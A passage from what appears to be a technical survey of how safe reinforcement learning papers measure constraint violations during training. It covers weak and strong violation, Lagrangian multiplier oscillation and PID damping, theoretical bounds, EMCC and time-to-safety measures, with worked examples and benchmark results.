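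If costs are counted in the same way, the total cost is the cost rate multiplied by the number of steps, so readers can calculate it from a paper that reports both. Reporting the rate at a fixed number of steps also prevents a long run from diluting an early burst of costs. At one million steps, the extended version of run B has the same cost rate as the original, 0.056, however long it continues afterwards.

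## Cost above the limit, and why safe episodes should not cancel unsafe ones

The cost rate doesn't distinguish run A, which never exceeded the limit, from runs C and D, whose epochs with no cost offset their epochs at 40. Adding up only the cost above the limit avoids this problem.

### Weak and strong violation

As before, $\pi_n$ is the agent's policy in epoch $n$ of a run with $N$ equal epochs. The run's weak violation is the sum of the differences between cost and limit, whether positive or negative:

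$$V_{\text{weak}} = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl(J_c(\pi_n)-d\bigr).$$

Its strong violation leaves out the negative terms:

$$V_{\text{strong}} = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\max\bigl(0,\;J_c(\pi_n)-d\bigr).$$

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) studied both sums in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* and pointed out that the weak one allows "error cancellations". Other papers use different names. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026), for example, calls the sums soft and hard violation.

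| Run | Sum of epochs above the limit | Sum of epochs below it | Weak violation | Strong violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −500 | −500 | 0 |
| B | 3,500 | −400 | 3,100 | 3,500 |
| C | 675 | −1,175 | −500 | 675 |
| D | 675 | −1,175 | −500 | 675 |

These totals are in cost per episode, added over epochs. Each epoch has ten episodes, so run B's 3,500 corresponds to 35,000 more unsafe steps than the limit allowed.

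Weak violation divided by $N$ is the average episodic cost minus the limit, so a run passes the cost-rate test exactly when its weak violation is zero or less. Weak violation therefore fits if the constraint applies to the average episode. If the constraint applies to every policy, strong violation fits, because it is zero only if every policy met the limit.

Reward can cancel in the same way. Suppose the best policy within the limit earns 20 per episode, while a policy that exceeds the limit earns 27 and an overcautious one earns 13. An agent that alternates between the last two averages 20, so the signed sum of its shortfalls is zero, even though it never ran a policy that was both safe and good. Learning theorists use "regret" to mean the shortfall from the best safe policy, and they distinguish weak and strong regret as they do for violation.

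### What a weak guarantee covers

Theorems in this area describe how these totals grow as training gets longer. Theorists call a total sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of episodes, for instance in proportion to the square root of that number. The average per episode then shrinks towards zero.

Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that if the total strong violation is $V$, at most $V/\varepsilon$ episodes can have an expected cost that exceeds the limit by $\varepsilon$ or more. If $V$ grows sublinearly, such episodes become a vanishing share of all episodes as training goes on.

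A sublinear weak bound gives no such assurance. If an agent's cost alternates between 50 and 0 forever, its weak violation never rises above 25. But its strong violation grows by 25 every two episodes, and half of its episodes are unsafe.

The weak bound does cover a policy drawn at random from training. Rearranging the definition gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}J_c(\pi_n) = d + \frac{V_{\text{weak}}}{N}.$$

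The left-hand side is the expected cost for a developer who saves every policy and picks one uniformly at random before each episode. Theorists call this a mixture policy. If weak violation is sublinear, the mixture's expected cost approaches the limit or falls below it.

Developers rarely deploy such a mixture. For a PointGoal1 run with 333 epochs, they would have to store 333 networks and keep switching between them. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) add in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that the guarantee holds only on average over the random draw, so any single policy may violate the constraint badly. Run C's mixture has an expected cost of 20, but 45% of draws would select a policy with a cost of 40.

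The weak bound gives no assurance to a developer who installs the last policy, because that policy may be one of the bad ones. It also doesn't protect people near the robot during training, because a later epoch at zero doesn't reduce the risk they faced in an epoch at 40. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, make the same point about self-driving cars, which cannot make up for earlier crashes by driving very carefully afterwards.

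### Why the multiplier overshoots

Lagrangian methods tend to produce costs similar to the alternating ones in this example. The multiplier $\lambda$ is a penalty on cost. After each epoch, it rises by $\alpha$ times the excess over the limit or falls by $\alpha$ times the shortfall below it.

Suppose the limit is 25, $\alpha$ is 0.01, and a multiplier of 1 balances reward against cost, keeping the policy's cost constant. Each policy update lowers the cost by 1 for every 0.01 that the multiplier is above 1, and raises it by 1 for every 0.01 below. Real policies respond less predictably, but this is enough to show the mechanism. Training starts with a cost of 45 and a multiplier of 1.

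| Epoch | Cost | Multiplier after the epoch | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 1.2 | −20 |
| 2 | 25 | 1.2 | −20 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.8 | +20 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.8 | +20 |
| 6 | 45 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 7 | 45 | 1.2 | −20 |

In epoch 2 the cost is exactly at the limit, so the multiplier stays at 1.2, the value it reached during the earlier violation. That is high enough for the next update to push the cost down to 5. The multiplier then starts to fall, and it takes two epochs to drop below 1. When the cost gets back to 25 in epoch 5, the multiplier is too low to keep it there, so the cost climbs to 45 again, and the cycle repeats from epoch 7.

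Over each six-epoch cycle, the cost averages exactly 25. Each cycle adds nothing to the weak violation and 40 to the strong violation, so after 600 epochs the weak total is 0 and the strong total is 4,000.

Stooke and colleagues use control theory to explain this behaviour. The multiplier is in effect a running total of past excess, and a controller that responds only to such a total is an integral controller. Badly tuned integral controllers are known for oscillating, with the control signal a quarter of a cycle behind the quantity it controls. They found this lag between multiplier and cost when they trained the four-legged Doggo robot to press buttons. In most of the Safety Gym environments, they saw oscillations or overshoot that was slow to settle.

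They also note that earlier convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods relied on changing the multiplier more slowly than the policy. With a slow multiplier, the agent may run many policies that break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

### Damping with a faster response

Stooke and colleagues' remedy is a PID controller, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. With $I$ for the running total of excess, which cannot go below zero, the multiplier becomes

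$$\lambda = \max\bigl(0,\;K_P\,(J_c-d) + K_I\,I + K_D\max(0,\,J_c-J_c^{\text{prev}})\bigr),$$

where $J_c^{\text{prev}}$ is the previous epoch's cost and the three constants set the strength of each term. If $K_P$ and $K_D$ are zero, the rule is essentially the ordinary Lagrangian one.

The proportional term responds to the current excess and disappears as soon as the excess does. Suppose that, in the example above, $K_I$ stays at 0.01 and $K_P$ is also 0.01. After epoch 1, the integral part is 1.2 and the proportional part adds 0.2, so the multiplier is 1.4 and the cost falls by 40, to 5. After epoch 2, the integral part is 1.0 and the proportional part subtracts 0.2, so the multiplier is 0.8 and the cost rises to 25. In epoch 3 the excess is zero and the multiplier is 1, so the cost stays at 25. The cost settles this quickly only because of the particular numbers in the example, but a proportional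 term half as strong would also damp the swings.

The derivative term increases the penalty while the cost is rising, even if the cost is still below the limit. On the button-pressing task, this term prevented overshoot and slowed the cost's approach to the limit.

Stooke and colleagues measured the benefit with a "cost figure of merit", the sum of all excess cost during training. This is an estimate of strong violation from the agent's training data. They tried a wide range of $K_I$ values on four tasks, with four runs per setting. Adding a proportional term reduced the total excess cost on every task as long as $K_I$ was below 0.1.

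Raising $K_I$ alone also reduced the swings, but at high values the multiplier jumped between extremes and the agent earned less reward. Müller and colleagues found instead, in a small simulated problem, that a larger step size made the cost swing faster but did not make the swings smaller.

*Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after a lot of tuning. On a car-navigation task, the PID version had a lower mean cost (13.7 against 16.7) but a higher 99th percentile (83 against 64). This comparison looked at the distribution of episode costs and didn't measure how much the cost swung over training, so it only partly conflicts with the earlier result.

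### Damping with regularisation

Theorists have mostly used regularisation, which adds terms to the objective to discourage extreme values. One term rewards the policy for keeping its actions somewhat random, and another pulls the multiplier towards zero. With both terms, the problem has a single solution, and the updates move towards it instead of circling it.

The drawback is that the result solves a slightly different problem. In the example, if the software multiplies $\lambda$ by 0.95 before each update, the swings shrink by about 2.5% per epoch, but the cost settles at 30. It stays 5 above the limit because a constant excess of that size is needed to replace the 5% that the multiplier loses each time. Multiplying by 0.8 damps the swings much faster, but the cost settles at 45. A designer can correct for this by setting a stricter limit internally. With a factor of 0.95 and an internal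 limit of 20, the cost settles at 25.

*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) compares several methods on one small problem. The ordinary method oscillated, and its last policy broke the constraint. The regularised method's oscillations died down, and it met the constraint. The best method was an "optimistic" one, which extrapolates from recent updates. It barely oscillated, met the constraint, and earned slightly more reward than the regularised method.

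The "last iterate" in the title is the policy from the last update. A method has last-iterate convergence if the policies themselves, and not only their average, approach the best safe policy. A developer who installs the last policy needs this property.

### From an open question to near-constant violation

Efroni and colleagues analysed four algorithms for problems with a finite number of states and actions, where the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, rewards or costs in advance. Two of them solve a linear programme before each episode to find the best policy under the most favourable assumptions that fit the data. Their strong violation and strong regret grow roughly as $\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ episodes.

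The other two algorithms use a Lagrange multiplier, and Efroni and colleagues could prove a $\sqrt{K}$ bound only for their weak totals. Lagrangian methods need much less computation. With 1,000 states, 5 actions and 100 steps per episode, the larger of the two linear programmes would have on the order of 500 million variables. Efroni and colleagues suspected that the weaker guarantee was a limitation of these methods and not just of their proof, and asked whether anyone could do better.

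Müller and colleagues were the first to prove sublinear bounds on both strong regret and strong violation for an efficient primal-dual method, which adjusts the policy and the multiplier together in small steps. Both quantities grow no faster than about $K^{0.93}$. Their algorithm adds regularisation and weakens it for longer runs, so that the resulting bias disappears.

This is barely sublinear. Halving the bound on average excess per episode would take about 20,000 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many under a $\sqrt{K}$ bound.

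Müller and colleagues also tested the algorithm on randomly generated problems with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. They made reward conflict with safety so that the constraint would not be too easy to satisfy. Averaged over five runs, the ordinary primal-dual method did better on the weak totals and the regularised one did better on the strong totals. The ordinary method kept breaking the constraint for as long as it ran.

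These experiments support the explanation of the oscillations better than they support the theorem. Müller and colleagues chose the algorithm's settings by experiment because, with the theorem's settings, it would have needed very many episodes to show any benefit.

Stradi and colleagues then proved a $\sqrt{K}$ bound for both strong totals, also with a primal-dual method. Before each policy update, their algorithm makes an optimistic estimate of the current policy's cost. It sets the multiplier (the fine) to a fixed high value if the estimate is above the limit, and to zero otherwise. No fine carries over from earlier violations, so the lag in the example above cannot arise in the same way. However, the bound limits the total over training, and the last policy could still be one of the few bad ones.

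*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) combines regularisation with a stricter internal limit. Its algorithm, FlexDOME, starts with a large safety margin and reduces it as the agent learns. The margin shrinks slowly enough to stay larger than the combined error from optimisation, limited data and regularisation, and once it covers that error, the bound on each episode's violation is zero.

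| Method | Strong violation | Strong reward regret | Guarantee for the last policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, linear programming | $\sqrt{K}$ | $\sqrt{K}$ | Not given |
| Müller and colleagues | $K^{0.93}$ | $K^{0.93}$ | Yes |
| Stradi and colleagues | $\sqrt{K}$ | $\sqrt{K}$ | Not given |
| FlexDOME | Near-constant | $K^{5/6}$ | Yes |

All of these rates omit logarithmic factors, which is why FlexDOME's violation is only "near-constant". The safety margin also reduces reward. Halving the bound on FlexDOME's average regret takes 64 times as many episodes, compared with four times for Stradi and colleagues' method.

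"Constant" here means that the bound hardly depends on the number of episodes, but the constant can be enormous. The proof allows for the largest possible violation in every episode of an initial period whose length grows with at least the ninth power of the episode length. This factor alone is about two million for five-step episodes and $10^{27}$ for the 1,000-step episodes of Safety Gym, which is far more episodes than any robot will run.

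The algorithm did much better than this in experiments with 20 states, five actions and five steps per episode. Its violation stayed near zero over five runs, while the violations of two other primal-dual methods kept growing. But Zuo, Wang and He ran these experiments with only 0.00001 times the safety margin that the theorem relies on, because the theoretical margin was too conservative.

### Assumptions behind the theorems

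Efroni and colleagues' linear-programming methods require only that some policy meets the constraint. The primal-dual methods in the table require a policy that meets it with some margin, which is called Slater's condition. This is easy to satisfy in PointGoal1, since a robot that stands still outside the hazards incurs no cost. But some of the algorithms also use the size of the margin in their settings. Stradi and colleagues' method, for example, takes it as an input, and a designer may not know it before training.

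A bigger obstacle is that the four methods in the table are tabular. They keep a separate count for every combination of state and action, and their estimates for a combination become more certain each time the agent tries it. A robot with continuous sensor readings almost never sees exactly the same state twice, so it can't build up useful counts. Its policy is also a neural network, and the proofs don't account for the fact that an update that improves a network's behaviour in one state can make it worse in another.

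Lu and colleagues go beyond tables to cover policies that compute action probabilities from a weighted sum of known features, provided the features describe the problem accurately enough. Their primal-dual method needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$ policy updates to produce a last policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe one, compared with $1/\varepsilon^{10}$ for Müller and colleagues' method. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constants, that is about 3,200 updates instead of ten billion. But the result covers only the last policy and doesn't limit how much excess cost the agent incurs during training.

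None of the bounds rules out violations altogether. As Müller and colleagues point out, an agent that knows nothing about its environment can't tell that an action is unsafe before trying it. Theorems that guarantee zero violation assume the agent knows more at the start.

### Measuring excess cost in practice

Tomilin and colleagues include a version of strong violation in their CRAX benchmark. Their cumulative violation is the average excess over training, divided by the limit. For $N$ evenly spaced evaluations it is

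$$\frac{1}{d\,N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max\bigl(0,\;\hat{J}_c(\pi_n)-d\bigr),$$

where $\hat{J}_c$ is the estimated cost. Run A scores 0, run B scores 1.4, and runs C and D both score 0.27. Run B's score means that, averaged over training, its excess was 140% of the limit.

Dividing by the limit makes tasks with different limits easier to compare. But dividing by the length of training has the same weakness as the cost rate, because a longer safe period at the end lowers the score even if there was an early burst of violations. If run B continued safely until epoch 1,000, its score would fall from 1.4 to 0.14, although its strong violation would still be 3,500.

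Noise also inflates the total excess, because random errors tend to cancel in a signed sum but an excess can't be negative. The policy from the first section costs 200 in one episode out of ten and nothing in the rest. Its expected cost is 20, so its true strong violation is zero. If each epoch has 30 episodes, however, some epoch averages will exceed the limit of 25 by chance, and the measured excess will average about 2.5 per epoch. Calculating the excess separately for each episode would give an average of 17.5. Papers should therefore state whether they compare the limit with single episodes or with averages, and how many episodes each average includes.

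### Four algorithms over 500 million steps

In June 2026, Tomilin and colleagues reported cumulative violation for four algorithms on the easiest level of eight tasks. They trained each algorithm for 500 million steps with ten seeds and a cost limit of 25. PPOLag is their version of PPO-Lagrangian, and PPOPID adds the PID rule. P3O increases a penalty on cost when the agent breaks the limit. FOCOPS restricts how far each update can move the policy while limiting the policy's expected cost.

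They also scored how quickly each algorithm learned, using the area under its reward curve relative to the best final reward on the task. P3O had the highest average score, 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPOLag and 0.48 for PPOPID. But P3O also had the most cumulative violation on every task where any algorithm broke the limit, except Point Circle, in which a robot earns reward for circling a point and incurs cost for leaving a permitted area.

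PPOPID violated the cost limit less than PPOLag on every task where either method exceeded it. This is good evidence that damping the multiplier reduces excess cost, since the two methods differ mainly in how they update the multiplier. The gap was small at the end of training, so a table of final results would not have shown most of this benefit.

Humanoid Velocity shows most clearly that final results can leave out violations during training. In this task, a simulated two-legged robot earns reward for moving forward and incurs a cost whenever it exceeds a speed limit. All four algorithms finished within the cost limit, but PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O had all exceeded it during training. P3O's average excess over the whole run was greater than the limit itself, so its cumulative violation was more than 1.

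FOCOPS never went over the limit on this task, but it barely learned to move forward. A robot that hardly moves can't break a speed limit, so this result is weak evidence that FOCOPS can train a robot to walk safely. On two other tasks, no algorithm ever exceeded the limit. Even PPO, which ignores cost, finished within it, so a score of zero on those tasks doesn't show that a method controls cost well.

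The measure uses evaluation cost, so it can miss a short spike between two evaluations and any excess caused only by exploration noise. For a robot that learns on real hardware, the same formula would be more informative if it used the cost the agent incurred during training.

### Harm below the limit

Ray and colleagues' objection to ignoring cost below the limit also applies to strong violation. An agent that spends 25 steps of every episode in hazards scores zero, the same as one that never enters a hazard.

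Strong violation can rank two runs in the wrong order. Suppose an agent has a cost of 26 in each of 100 epochs. Its strong violation is 100, compared with 675 for run C. But it takes 26,000 unsafe steps and run C takes 20,000, so run C is safer if each unsafe step carries equal risk.

The ranking makes more sense when harm begins at a threshold. Zuo, Wang and He cite power grids, where repeated overloads put thermal stress on equipment, and automated anaesthesia, where a few severe errors can do irreversible harm. Giving a patient too little anaesthetic later does not undo the harm from an earlier overdose.

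Even then, strong violation counts every unit of excess equally. A single epoch at a cost of 700 adds 675 to the total, as much as run C's 45 violations combined. If severe violations are much worse than mild ones, the total should give them more weight, for example by squaring each epoch's excess.

Total cost and strong violation measure different things, and a paper can easily report both. Run B stands out on both measures, with 56,000 unsafe steps and a strong violation of 3,500. Runs A and C have the same total cost but differ in strong violation, which is 675 for run C. Runs C and D tie on both measures because a sum ignores the order of its terms. Run D stayed above the limit for 45 epochs in a row, while run C was never above it for more than one epoch at a time.

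## How long violations last and how quickly training recovers

Runs C and D have the same final average, cost rate and excess cost, and each breaks the limit in 45% of its epochs. A measure must account for the order of unsafe events to tell them apart. Some measures time each unbroken stretch of unsafe steps within an episode, and others count the epochs training takes to return to the limit after each violation.

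### When one long violation is worse

A long violation is worse than many short ones when damage builds up while the agent is unsafe and fades while it is safe. Suppose a motor warms by 1 degree on every unsafe step and cools by 1 degree on every safe step, down to room temperature. Forty unsafe steps scattered through an episode never warm it by more than a degree or so, but forty in a row warm it by 40 degrees.

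The same thing can happen across epochs. Suppose each unsafe step causes one unit of wear, and maintenance after each epoch can repair up to 250 units, which is what ten episodes at the limit would cause. If $U_n$ is the number of unsafe steps in epoch $n$, the unrepaired wear is

$$W_n = \max(0,\; W_{n-1} + U_n - 250).$$

In run C, an epoch at a cost of 40 leaves 150 units unrepaired, and maintenance clears them after the next epoch. In run D, 150 units accumulate in each of the first 45 epochs, for a total of 6,750, and maintenance doesn't clear them all until epoch 72. A robot that breaks down at 1,000 units would survive run C but fail in the seventh epoch of run D.

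The order of the steps doesn't affect the overall chance of injury if every unsafe step carries the same independent risk. If that risk is 1 in 100,000, the 20,000 unsafe steps in either run give about an 18% chance of at least one injury.

Many short violations can also be worse than one long one. If the harm comes from impact, a robot that hits a wall 40 times does more damage than one that hits it once and stays against it for 40 steps. Scattered violations are harder to guard against, too. A supervisor keeping people away from the robot could let them back after epoch 45 in run D, but not until epoch 90 in run C.

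### The longest unsafe stretch in an episode

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that the usual constraint on expected cost treats rare severe events as equal to frequent mild ones. They propose a measure called expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC, which they calculate in five steps:

1. Find the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps in each training episode.
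2. Divide it by the length of the episode.
3. Take the highest of these fractions in each epoch.
4. Split training into three equal parts.
5. In each part, average the highest tenth of the epoch values.

In symbols, let $L_{n,e}$ be the longest unsafe stretch in episode $e$ of epoch $n$, and $T_{n,e}$ the length of that episode. If $H$ is the set of epochs in the highest tenth of one part of training, then

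$$\text{EMCC} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{n \in H}\;\max_{e}\;\frac{L_{n,e}}{T_{n,e}}.$$

Suppose a run has 90 epochs, each with three episodes of 1,000 steps. In one epoch, the first episode has two unsafe stretches, of 30 and 10 steps, and the second has one of 12. The third has 60 unsafe steps, but the robot always leaves the hazard after one step. The longest stretches therefore take up 0.030, 0.012 and 0.001 of their episodes, so the epoch's value is 0.030, even though the third episode had the highest cost. Each part of training has 30 epochs, so its score is the average of the three highest values. If those are 0.030, 0.050 and 0.100, the score is 0.060.

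The episodic costs of runs A to D don't determine their EMCC, because an episode with a cost of 40 could contain one stretch of 40 steps or 40 separate steps. If each episode's unsafe steps all came in one stretch, the scores would be:

| Run | First third | Second third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

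EMCC clearly shows run B's early burst, and splitting training into thirds keeps a long safe period from diluting it. But EMCC measures how long violations last only within episodes, so it doesn't detect that run D was over the limit for 45 epochs in a row. Run D even scores better than run C in the last third.

### Equal cost rates, different stretches

Eckel and colleagues compared several algorithms, including CPO and WCSAC (worst-case soft actor-critic), on Circle2D-3, a small task with a cost limit of 5. WCSAC constrains the average cost of the worst episodes instead of the average over all episodes. Both algorithms had a cost rate of 0.11, so they spent the same share of their training steps in unsafe states. In the last third of training, however, CPO had an EMCC of 0.20 and WCSAC had 0.50. In the epochs that determined WCSAC's score, its worst episodes contained an unbroken run of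 unsafe steps about half the length of the episode.

WCSAC did better on final cost, however, finishing at 0.01, while CPO finished at 8.28, above the limit. A developer who planned to train in simulation and install the last policy would have good reason to choose WCSAC, but someone working near the robot late in training might well have preferred CPO.

A policy that is always unsafe can also get a fairly good EMCC. TRPO-Lagrangian had an EMCC of 0.19 in the last third, slightly better than CPO's, while its cost stayed at about 9, almost twice the limit. EMCC doesn't take the limit into account, so it can't show whether a policy is safe. It is useful only alongside a measure based on the limit, such as excess cost.

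The score can also depend on how often the algorithm updates its policy. Eckel and colleagues used 10 or 20 episodes per epoch for the on-policy methods, such as CPO, and one for the off-policy methods, such as WCSAC, which also learn from stored experience. The highest value among ten episodes is likely to be greater than the value of a single episode, even if the agents behave identically.

Suppose every episode has a 5% chance of containing a 500-step unsafe stretch and is otherwise safe. With one episode of 1,000 steps per epoch, about half of the worst tenth of epochs have a value of 0.5 and the rest have a value of 0, so EMCC is 0.25. With ten episodes per epoch, about 40% of epochs contain at least one long stretch, so every epoch in the worst tenth has a value of 0.5 and EMCC is 0.5. On Circle2D-3 this effect would have raised CPO's score, so it can't explain why WCSAC's was higher,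 but it could reverse a closer comparison. Taking the worst episodes from equal numbers of steps would remove most of the problem.

The study used three seeds per method, and EMCC depends on the worst tenth of the epochs, so one bad run could greatly affect the score. The Circle2D-3 result is good evidence that methods with equal cost rates can have unsafe stretches of very different lengths, but weak evidence that WCSAC generally has longer ones than CPO.

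EMCC is also sensitive to brief interruptions. If a robot spends 500 steps in a hazard but leaves for one step in every 20, its longest stretch is 19 steps, and its score falls from 0.5 to 0.019. A motor would hardly cool down in one step. Researchers could ignore gaps shorter than the system's recovery time, as long as they report the cut-off.

### Episodes that end early

Dividing by episode length matters most when episodes can end early. Eckel and colleagues found that early termination made episodic cost look low on Hopper, the task in which a fall ends the episode. If the robot is unsafe for 20 steps in a row and then falls at step 80, dividing 20 by 80 gives 0.25. The same stretch in a 1,000-step episode would give 0.02.

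Dividing by episode length can also exaggerate progress. As the robot learns to balance and its episodes get longer, its EMCC falls even if every unsafe stretch still lasts 20 steps. Those 20 steps do the same damage to a hot motor or a trapped hand whatever happens in the rest of the episode, so it makes sense to also report the longest stretch in steps or seconds.

When the first violation ends the episode, as in Thomas and colleagues' training runs, no stretch of violations can be longer than one step. A fall at step 100 gives a fraction of 0.01, and a fall at step 500 gives 0.002. EMCC then measures only how soon the worst episodes end.

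### From the start of a violation to its end

Epoch averages are enough to measure recovery across epochs, but papers often describe recovery without timing it. *SB-TRPO* claims that temporary rises in cost are usually "corrected quickly" and refers readers to a plot. OmniSafe's *Case Study*, a documentation page, describes oscillations by the largest violation and by how often cost stays below the limit, and both measures would be the same for runs C and D.

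Belouadah and colleagues introduced three measures of recovery alongside their algorithm CSPO in 2026. They call an epoch safe if its average episodic cost is at or below the limit.

Violation frequency is the share of epochs above the limit after the first 30% of training. Time to safety is the number of epochs from the start of a violation to the first safe epoch. If a violation starts in epoch 40 and the next safe epoch is 47, the time to safety is 7. Reward preservation is the return after the violation divided by the return before it, so a value of 0.8 means the agent lost a fifth of its return while getting back within the limit.

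| Run | Epochs above the limit, all of training | Violation frequency after 30% | Mean time to safety, all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0% | No violations |
| B | 20% | 0% | 20 |
| C | 45% | 43% | 1 |
| D | 45% | 21% | 45 |

Runs C and D differ in time to safety. Run D's violation frequency after the cut-off is also half of run C's, but only because most of run D's violations came early. Both runs were above the limit for the same number of epochs in total.

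Run B benefits most from the cut-off. Its burst at a cost of 200 ended by epoch 20, so its violation frequency is zero, the same as run A's. Excluding early epochs can be reasonable, because almost any algorithm that starts with a random policy will break the limit at first, and a researcher may want to know how well it controls cost after that. But on a physical robot, the excluded period is likely to be the most dangerous. In the CSPO experiments, that period covered three million steps.

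Belouadah and colleagues state the cut-off for violation frequency but not for time to safety. If the cut-off applied to both, the time to safety for run D's violation would be 15 counted from the cut-off or 45 counted from the start of the violation.

### Results for CSPO

CSPO is a Lagrangian method with an extra penalty that applies only when cost is above the limit. The penalty grows with the excess and is weaker where a small change to the policy would change cost a lot. It is meant to bring the agent back within the limit quickly without the overshoot that an ordinary multiplier causes.

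Belouadah and colleagues trained it on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds and a limit of 25. The table compares it with PPO-Lagrangian and APPO, another Lagrangian method that adds a penalty on excess cost. Belouadah and colleagues label the second set of figures as the number of violations, but these must be violating epochs, because 110 separate violations lasting 26 epochs each on HalfCheetah would take almost 2,900 epochs, and each run had only 500.

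| Task | Time to safety in epochs, CSPO / PPO-Lag. / APPO | Violating epochs, CSPO / PPO-Lag. / APPO |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 3.1 / 7.1 / 4.1 | 66 / 112 / 116 |
| PointButton | 3.7 / 5.1 / 5.2 | 104 / 83 / 145 |
| CarGoal | 4.2 / 7.2 / 4.4 | 117 / 141 / 135 |
| CarButton | 4.5 / 11.8 / 5.0 | 116 / 214 / 142 |
| Ant | 5.2 / 14.0 / 4.6 | 123 / 122 / 139 |
| Humanoid | 4.9 / 9.7 / 4.2 | 101 / 140 / 135 |
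| HalfCheetah | 8.2 / 26.3 / 3.2 | 40 / 110 / 84 |
| Hopper | 2.3 / 20.7 / 3.0 | 13 / 83 / 129 |
| Swimmer | 4.4 / 8.7 / 5.2 | 20 / 28 / 25 |

CSPO recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian on every task. APPO recovered faster than CSPO on Ant, Humanoid and HalfCheetah. On several of the other tasks, the difference between APPO and CSPO is small compared with the variation between seeds.

Real results on Ant, a four-legged robot with a speed limit, resemble runs C and D. CSPO and PPO-Lagrangian finished with almost the same cost, 24.5 and 24.3, and had almost the same number of violating epochs, but PPO-Lagrangian's violations lasted nearly three times as long on average. Dividing the number of violating epochs by the average duration suggests about 24 separate violations per run for CSPO and nine for PPO-Lagrangian. CSPO's pattern is better if damage builds up as a violation continues, but PPO-Lagrangian's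 may be better if each new violation does fresh damage.

A method that recovers faster can still have more unsafe epochs. On PointButton, CSPO's violations were shorter than PPO-Lagrangian's, but CSPO crossed the limit more often and so spent more epochs above it. On HalfCheetah, APPO recovered in less than half the time CSPO took but had twice as many violating epochs. Papers therefore need to report time to safety and violation frequency together.

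Belouadah and colleagues found that CSPO took longer to recover where cost was very sensitive to changes in the policy: 5.3 epochs against 3.6 on Ant, 6.2 against 2.3 on Humanoid and 7.5 against 4.2 on HalfCheetah. This fits CSPO's design, which makes smaller corrections in those regions to avoid overshooting. The researchers set the strength of the correction to 0.3 for the navigation tasks and 0.85 for the walking, running and swimming tasks. Higher values speed up recovery but temporarily reduce reward.

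### What recovery times leave out

Random variation between episodes strongly affects short recovery times. Suppose a policy's expected cost is exactly at the limit of 25, and each epoch's average is equally likely to land above or below it. About half the epochs will look like violations, and each apparent violation will last two epochs on average, although the policy never breaks the constraint. CSPO's average of 3.1 epochs on PointGoal is not much longer, so some of its violations may be noise. PPO-Lagrangian's average of 14 epochs on Ant is much harder to explain as noise.

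Noise can also split a real violation into several shorter ones. If a policy is slightly above the limit for 45 epochs, but each epoch has a 40% chance of looking safe, the measured violations will last only 2.5 epochs on average. A researcher could reduce this problem by requiring two or three safe epochs in a row before counting a recovery.

An average can also hide the longest violation. A run with one 45-epoch violation and 45 one-epoch violations has a mean time to safety of about 2 epochs. Reporting the longest violation next to the mean would prevent this.

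A violation that continues until training stops has no time to safety. If the average covers only completed violations, an algorithm could improve its score by failing to recover from its worst violation. Such a violation is better reported separately, as lasting at least the number of epochs recorded for it.

None of these measures accounts for the size of a violation. An epoch with a cost of 26 counts the same as one with a cost of 200, so researchers still need excess cost to distinguish small violations from large ones.

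Reward preservation helps detect an agent that gets back within the limit by giving up on the task or, on Hopper, by falling sooner. On Hopper, reward preservation was 0.82 for PPO-Lagrangian and 1.00 for CSPO. Shorter episodes could explain some of PPO-Lagrangian's lost reward, but confirming this would require episode lengths.

The ratio becomes unreliable when returns are close to zero. On CarButton, where CSPO's final return was only 0.70, its reward preservation was 1.005 with a standard deviation of 0.347. Negative returns can reverse the ratio's meaning, because a fall from −1 to −2 gives a ratio of 2, which looks like an improvement. Even with positive returns, a value below 1 isn't necessarily bad. If a robot earned extra reward by driving through hazards, it should lose that reward when it stops doing so.

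### Violations near the limit

Belouadah and colleagues exclude violations based on when they occur, while Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation*, exclude them based on cost. They consider only updates with costs near the limit, which they call the safety-critical area, and report the share of those that break the constraint by more than a small margin. When the task was to balance a pole on a cart, the share was 4.0% for their own method, 6.0% for CPO and 46.3% for one of the Lagrangian methods.

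This measures how precisely an algorithm controls cost once it gets close to the limit, and it doesn't penalise a poor starting policy. But Dai and colleagues don't give the width of the area, and the width can determine the result. For runs C and D, an area from 10 to 40 would include the 45 epochs at 40 and the last ten at 20, so both runs would score 82%. An area from 15 to 35 would include only the last ten, and both would score zero. Run B would score zero in either case, because its burst at 200 is far outside both areas.

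An algorithm that never comes near the limit gets no score, as happened with CPO on HalfCheetah and another method on Ant. The measure therefore leaves out algorithms that stay far above the limit throughout training, which would be the most dangerous ones to run on a robot.

### Recovery by a deadline

For some systems, the average recovery time matters less than whether the agent recovers before damage occurs. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) applies this criterion to environments that change during use. After a change, the agent has to keep its average rate of violations below a tolerated level over a fixed recovery period. The method uses past changes to estimate how large a change the agent can handle within that period. If it forecasts a larger change, it restricts the agent's actions beforehand.

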